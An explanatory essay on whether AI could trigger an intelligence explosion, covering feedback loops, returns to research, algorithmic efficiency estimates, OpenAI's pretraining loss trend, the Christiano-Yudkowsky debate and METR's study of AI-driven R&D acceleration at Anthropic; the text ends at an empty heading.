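Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the programs around a model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and so more chips. Each loop has its own delays:

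| What AI improves | Time for one generation | Generations in ten years | Total gain at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Seconds to days | Thousands | Gains run out first |
| A newly trained model | About 3 months | 40 | 45 times |
| Chip technology | Many months (here, a year) | 10 | 2.6 times |
| Chip factories | Years (here, three) | 3 | 1.3 times |

The 10% gain is only illustrative and can't be right for agent software. At one generation a day, ten years of 10% gains would multiply capability by a number with more than 150 digits. The outer agent in AIDE² proposed a rewrite about every two hours, but improvements became rarer. Ord expects this in general, because an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness while the model stays the same soon runs out of improvements. The loop with the shortest generations therefore probably has the least room to improve.

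Training a new model offers more room for improvement, and AI can also shorten the training. A more efficient training method lets a laboratory train an equally good model in less time, or a better model in the same time. It can't use the whole gain for both, so shortening a generation leaves less of the gain for improving the model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers training time as a possible bottleneck. Ord expects that training times would fall for a while and then reach a minimum.

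The time per generation varies widely within the chip loops. A factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but a better chip-printing machine must first be built and installed. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and Ord estimates that developing their successor could take decades.

Slower loops may still be more likely to accelerate. Forethought puts the chance that a loop would speed up by itself after full automation at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, before allowing for obstacles such as regulation. Chip production has the highest estimate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, provided that materials don't run short. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth faster than exponential. Acceleration is less certain for software because twice as many researchers may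 not find twice as many ideas.

Forethought doesn't think the slowest part of the process would hold back everything else. Software development is entirely virtual, so AI will probably automate it first, and the resulting progress could shorten the delays in making chips. In one of its scenarios, software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000, then progress slows until AI can also improve the chips. This is plausible, but it assumes that better software can shorten physical work. Better engineering may make a factory quicker to build, but some steps, such as letting concrete set, would still take time.

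Forethought estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, could at most double every day. This is a theoretical limit, not a forecast, and it is far faster than any pace in the table and about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Forethought bases it partly on the fact that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. Even at that pace, a year would contain only 365 doublings, so growth would not become infinite in finite time.

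### The choice of scale

All these models need a numerical measure of capability, and no standard one exists. Princeton CITP uses computer chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over more than 30 years, hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, but playing strength rose almost linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players.

As with the scores in Chalmers's chain, the shape of the growth depends on the scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64%, which means odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 200-point advantage means odds of about 3.2 to 1, and a 1,000-point advantage means odds of more than 300 to 1. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs improved in a straight line in Elo and exponentially in playing strength. Neither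 scale is clearly the right one for predicting how good a program would be at designing its successor.

The value of r changes with the scale too. If A grows exponentially, r is 1 when measured on A but 0 when measured on the logarithm of A, which rises at a constant speed. Tadepalli likewise notes that the level of technology has no natural units and bases his analysis on ratios that don't depend on the choice of units.

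Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, so researchers who disagree about which of the two to use can still agree on whether there is a singularity. This doesn't hold when one of the scales has a maximum. Suppose that a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, and finally none at all. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, which is a singularity, while the share of tasks it gets right goes from 99% to 99.9% to its maximum of 100%.

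Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. A model with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the tested kind at any length, but it could still be poor at other kinds of work and much worse than another model.

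### Fast growth without a singularity

Because generation times almost certainly have a minimum, a true singularity is very unlikely, but AI could still advance too fast for governments to keep up. As Ord observes, if AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the shape of growth, a decade's worth of progress would arrive every year. If a government took two years to write and pass a law, AI would meanwhile make what used to be 20 years of progress.

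In 1985, Solomonoff worried that new technology might arrive too quickly for society to adapt. He listed major inventions and theories of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. Society had used some of these badly even with decades to adapt. He hoped that intelligent machines could explain new technologies to people and predict their effects, but he wasn't sure that people would use the predictions wisely.

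It would also be hard to tell what kind of growth was under way. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, many people would assume that a singularity was near. But if the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year and would never become infinite. Whether growth is singular depends on its whole future course, so a few months of measurements can't settle the question. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, since a singularity is possible only if those times approach zero.

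In a model studied by Li and colleagues, an explosion made of many small steps is easier to notice in time than one made of a few large ones. The model is a version of Jones's equation in which improvements arrive at random and take effect at once. Li and colleagues calculate when an ideal observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives, could tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about seven months on average and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each one doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and real observers would see much less.

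## What chips, compute and algorithms show about the pace of improvement

Moore's law held for about half a century, with transistor counts doubling roughly every two years. Keeping up that steady pace took more and more research; each generation of computers did not simply make the next one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that a doubling took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

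### How a smooth curve hides rising effort

The growth rate of a technology is the product of two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × growth per researcher

Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort on chips rose about 18-fold, while the growth in transistor counts that each researcher produced fell about 18-fold, so the overall growth rate hardly changed. A graph of transistor counts shows only the combined result, and would look the same if a fixed number of researchers had kept finding improvements equally easily.

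A fixed team would in fact have fallen far behind. Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings. If difficulty rose evenly, each doubling was about 14% harder than the last. A workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have needed 2 years for the first doubling, 2.3 for the second and 2.6 for the third. By 2014 it would have completed about ten, and chips would have improved roughly a thousandfold instead of three millionfold. (This assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast.)

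### Thorstad's argument against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses the chip record to argue that self-improving AI would slow down. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, while the later ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, produced less than one. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

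Thorstad contrasts this with the growth that believers in a singularity expect. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he finds very little. Chalmers, for example, supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this single example comes from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

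Thorstad also doubts that better hardware brings a proportional gain in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves. Like the Elo ratings of chess programs, this evidence depends on the choice of scale.

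AI could supply the extra researchers. Thorstad answers that the easy discoveries are gone no matter who does the research, although he grants that AI would be better than people at handling large amounts of knowledge. He is right about the easy discoveries, but discoveries in chip research also got harder, and chips kept improving at the same pace because the workforce grew. So the outcome depends on whether better AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder.

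Figures from Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip progress would accelerate if AI could do all the research, even though the same figures show ideas getting harder to find. Chips doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the technology. If AI did the research, the same money would run twice as many AI researchers each time chips became twice as good. The next doubling would need only 14% more work than the last, so it would take 57% as long.

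That condition may well not hold, because chip research also needs test factories and measuring instruments, which copies of a program can't replace. Past returns may not last either. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. His argument works well against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but it is weaker against a few years of very fast growth. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

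### Growth in training compute and efficiency

AI developers can train a better model by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with 44 times less computation. Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times better over the same period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined the results of many tests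 and estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

| Study | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models | About 6 times |

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, their product grows thirtyfold. Using last year's methods to match this year's model would then take 30 times as much computation as last year's model used. If a new model came out every three months, the increase from one model to the next would be about 2.3-fold. A thirtyfold gain in these inputs doesn't make a model thirty times as capable.

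Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms an even larger role. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of the 2026 models used less than five times as much compute. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, they would have used 125 times as much.

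Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Studies of efficiency rely on such estimates, so if the estimates are too high for recent models, the studies understate how much more efficient training has become. But chips still matter for progress in algorithms, because researchers need them for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

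The supply of chips also limits how many AI researchers a laboratory could run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The human workforce behind Moore's law took about ten years to double, so a workforce of AI agents could grow much faster.

### Why the efficiency estimates differ so much

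In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho warns against trusting any single estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and the tests used to compare models soon become too easy. With so little data, one odd pair of models can give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

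Even the sixfold estimate ranges from 2 to 50 across families of models. The paper behind it also compares models of similar ability directly. This gives a median of about tenfold a year, with individual results from 2 to 400, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. One of Ho's statistical models also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

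Better data may have contributed more to the gains than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of training methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or less than a doubling each year.

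The result may be so low partly because these models are small. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of the compute in a very large training run, and some methods help more as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho discusses, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, though the experiments stopped at 10^18. Most of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

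On this account, much of the measured progress came from applying a few good ideas in ever larger training runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat that progress, which makes a software explosion less likely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. At fivefold a year, training compute grows by about 50% in three months but more than 15,000-fold in six years. Progress measured over three months therefore comes mostly from new ideas, while over six years the benefits of scale can be mistaken for new ideas.

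### Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. For chips, the figure was about five. With a fixed number of chips, fully automated research on AI software speeds up only if the figure for that software is above one.

If efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, the calculation is:

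returns = log(yearly growth in efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth in research effort)

The table applies this to the range of efficiency estimates. Nobody has a good measure of research effort, which includes people, their skills and the compute for their experiments, so the two growth rates in the table are only illustrations.

| Efficiency gain per year | Returns if effort grows 2.6-fold a year | Returns if effort grows 5-fold a year |
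|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 times | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 times | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Published estimates of the returns also fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Daniel Eth and Davidson point out that some estimates assume efficiency grows only threefold a year. If it actually grows tenfold, the returns by this calculation are about twice as high.

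Ho accepts this correction but thinks the estimates also contain an error in the opposite direction, because the models behind them attribute to research gains that came from larger training runs. The models may also understate the need for experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A million AI researchers could invent such ideas quickly, but they would have to wait for chips to test them at large scale.

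Ho now considers a software explosion less likely than he did before studying the evidence. He still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. Such a gain might come from better training data and practice tasks, which may depend less on scale than algorithms do.

### A steady trend that broke in 2026

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and the loss for the model is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is the same information in another form:

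perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from this training in prediction, and that other methods mostly make use of it. In November 2026 he published the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that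 METR's figure ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

These small reductions in loss apply to every token, so their effect compounds over a passage. A reduction of 0.022 multiplies the probability that the model gives to a correct 100-token passage by about nine, and a reduction of 0.156 multiplies it by about six million.

The steeper fall is also surprising because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 10%, loss goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and each drop is smaller than the last. As compute grows steadily, loss should therefore fall more and more slowly unless something else improves.

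However, the break may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum writer recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, because the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period. The post expresses doubt that this explains the break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. The timing of the break doesn't show whether help from AI caused it.

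Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

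Two broad indexes of capability show no matching break in 2026. METR's researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem. If that skill improved quickly while loss was nearly flat, capability could have grown steadily throughout.

Capability tests did show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared steady trends with trends that change pace, and found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

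At the start of 2026, extending OpenAI's loss trend would have produced a badly wrong forecast, while extending a capability index would have produced a good one, even though both covered much the same models. A steady trend is good evidence about next year only if the causes behind it stay the same. Moore's law lasted because chip makers kept adding researchers, and OpenAI's loss trend broke when something about its pretraining changed.

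### How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

A trend can also break in a single leap. In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published the results of its search for such leaps in 38 historical technology trends. It measured each leap by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten leaps clearly exceeded a century of progress, and 53 others were smaller or less certain.

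The first nuclear weapons increased the energy in a kilogram of explosive by as much as thousands of years of progress at the previous rate would have. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 carried messages that had previously gone by ship. Both used a physical effect that was new to the task. But the George Washington Bridge of 1931, whose main span was nearly twice as long as any before it, used a familiar design and a great deal of steel and money.

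Large leaps therefore do happen, but rarely, and none of these required a technology that improved itself. They are probably even rarer than in the study's sample, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after someone suspected a leap in them.

OpenAI's loss record would not count as a leap on this measure, because nine months at the new rate bring about as much progress as five years at the old one, and AI Impacts counted only events worth at least ten years. The change is also a steeper trend across several models, not a single jump. A steeper trend can matter more than a leap if it lasts. After a leap of five years, progress stays five years ahead of the old trend, but at seven times the old speed it gains another six years on that trend every year.

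### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, expects AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build a slightly worse one. People will use that one too, so growth will speed up before the most powerful systems arrive.

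Yudkowsky thinks that gradual changes in inputs can have abrupt effects. The Chicago reactor was built one layer of bricks at a time, but its chain reaction began to grow exponentially when k, the average number of further fissions caused by each fission, passed 1. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have no technology a third as good as ours. In a debate with Christiano that MIRI published in 2021, Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would have much effect on economic output before it became dangerous, partly because regulation and slow adoption would limit that effect.

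In reply to the chimpanzee example, Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for making technology. Their poor engineering is therefore weak evidence of what a slightly smaller brain could achieve if optimised for engineering. AI companies do optimise their systems for useful work, and they have strong reasons to sell a mediocre version while developing a better one. This is a good reason to expect useful intermediate systems, but it doesn't show how long that stage will last.

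The two men found one prediction they disagreed on. In 2021, Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then have favoured Yudkowsky's by about two to one, which is a modest shift because he hadn't expected the result either.

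When OpenAI published its loss record, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a fair criticism of forecasts based on loss alone. Even if loss followed a straight line, the graph would not show when a model could run a research project. The criticism is weaker against Christiano, who relies only on the general rule that cruder versions of an ability come first.

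Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect the old trends to fail once AI does most of the research, because those trends reflect a slowly growing human workforce. They disagree about how much warning there will be. Suppose AI does its share of research tasks instantly and at no cost, and people still have to do the rest. If AI's share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, research is twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. After ten, people no longer limit the pace. Christiano could point to the several years of obvious acceleration, and Yudkowsky could point out that most of the speedup comes at the end.

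The last tasks may not follow the same schedule as the others. If they are the hardest and AI learns them one at a time, the final stage could last many years, which would support Christiano's view. If they all depend on one missing ability, a single new model could take over all of them.

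## How much of AI development AI now does

The pace of AI research may soon depend on the tasks that people still have to do. Small agents have rewritten their own harnesses for days without help, but developing a new frontier model takes many more kinds of work: thinking of a change worth trying, writing the code, running experiments, training the model, evaluating it and deciding what to do with it. In late 2026, AI contributes to most of this work, while people supervise it and make the main decisions.

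### From an idea to a finished model

People choose the main research directions, but AI has become good at smaller choices. Anthropic compared the next steps Claude proposed at difficult moments in real research sessions with the ones human researchers chose. Models from 2025 beat the human choice about half the time, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* points out that day-to-day research consists largely of such decisions. That is fair, but a researcher can choose each step well and still be working on a question that wasn't worth asking. Other evidence on AI's ideas is mixed. Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI attempted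 whole projects.

AI writes most of the code. Engineers describe what they want and check the result, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

AI also does much of the work of running experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic says AI systems' scores on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Models also generally beat people who get 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they do much worse at complex debugging. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

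People still do the most important work in training itself. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR studied Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026 and concluded that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of the process. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life" in those parts.

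Evaluation is more automatic, because language models can grade many of the answers that other models give. They can't grade everything, and people see only a small part of what the agents do. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and sends the 50 most urgent to human reviewers.

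People also decide what to build, how fast to go and whether to release the result. The Decoder describes a scenario in which AI makes a company of 100 people as productive as one of 10,000 or more, but people keep control of its direction. Anthropic thinks it is on this path.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This increase doesn't imply that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast.

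The share of code that AI writes measures volume, and some code matters far more than the rest. If Claude writes 900 lines of routine tests and a researcher writes 100 lines that change how the model learns, Claude's share is 90% whether or not the researcher's change works. When code takes little effort to get, engineers are also more likely to ask for things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves, such as a tool they will use once.

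Coding is also only one part of research. If it took half of a researcher's week, instant coding would at most double their output, unless the extra code replaced some of the other work. For example, a researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that this doesn't mean eight times the research, but finds that a researcher's total output more than doubles in all the standard economic models he used. In one simple model, output is the square root of coding times other work, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption now that long code takes almost no effort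 to write. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

People's own estimates of their productivity are lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to suspect that even these estimates are too high.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part. Five levels of increasing autonomy follow, and the lower ones cover assistance and collaboration. At AL4, the AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. At AL5, it works with no human involvement.

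According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

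This is a better measure than a share of code, because it covers the whole process and shows who is in charge of each task. But Claude rated its own contribution, and a model can share the blind spots of the model it judges. The index also doesn't show how much each task matters. The 26% could include hundreds of routine tasks and leave out the few decisions that determine how good the next model is. The rise since February is more informative than the level, if Anthropic measured both months the same way.

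### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Neither figure measures how fast the models are improving. Anthropic let METR study this directly from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The study took staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

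METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the detailed results, most of which use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

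| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways to analyse AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

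The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement very uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also says that other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. As with the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the timing alone can't show how much AI helped.

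Readers can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR saw forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not describe them publicly. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies, and that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project.

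The hidden evidence doesn't necessarily point to a smaller effect. METR's staff had reason to be surprised by what they saw. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The tests are a larger weakness, because many have become too easy for Anthropic's models and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

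Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of change. The company would meet it if progress became twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI were a plausible cause. In a filing before its stock market debut, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the review or see the redacted evidence.

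### Do scarce chips limit what more AI researchers can add?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and researchers mainly improve efficiency. Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, efficiency has to contribute three, or three times as much as before, to double the total from two to four. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

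Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, a simple formula for the pace of research is:

pace = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same computing power, doing research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks the labour multiple may now be about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that the latest internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate.

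The formula includes a strong assumption about chips. It makes experiments important, but allows enough extra labour to compensate for any shortage of them. Other formulas don't. The table shows the pace of research when labour grows and the supply of chips for experiments stays the same:

| How well labour can replace chips | 4 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
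| Completely | 2.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
| Partly (Cotra's formula) | 2 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Poorly | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The rows are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of labour and chips, which both start at 1. With the harmonic mean, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double the pace without more chips.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which row is closest to the truth by studying how AI companies adjusted their spending as the relative prices of researchers and chips changed. Their results were inconclusive. Labour and compute replaced each other easily in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

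Companies value experiments highly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. A company that can hire researchers but still uses this much compute for experiments probably doesn't think more thought could replace them.

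However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too. The doubling is some evidence against the strictest limit, in the last row of the table. By Cotra's reasoning, the pace of efficiency research must have risen two to three times, and that limit is two. But AI may also have got more out of each experiment, by catching bugs before a run or stopping hopeless runs early, and gains of that kind have their own limit.

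A limited supply of chips can slow the acceleration of AI research without stopping it. In Cotra's formula, if the supply of chips stays the same, each further doubling of the pace of research takes four times as much labour. AI could supply that labour for a while, because an AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one. But AI researchers also need chips to run, and a laboratory can't use those chips for experiments at the same time.

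### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

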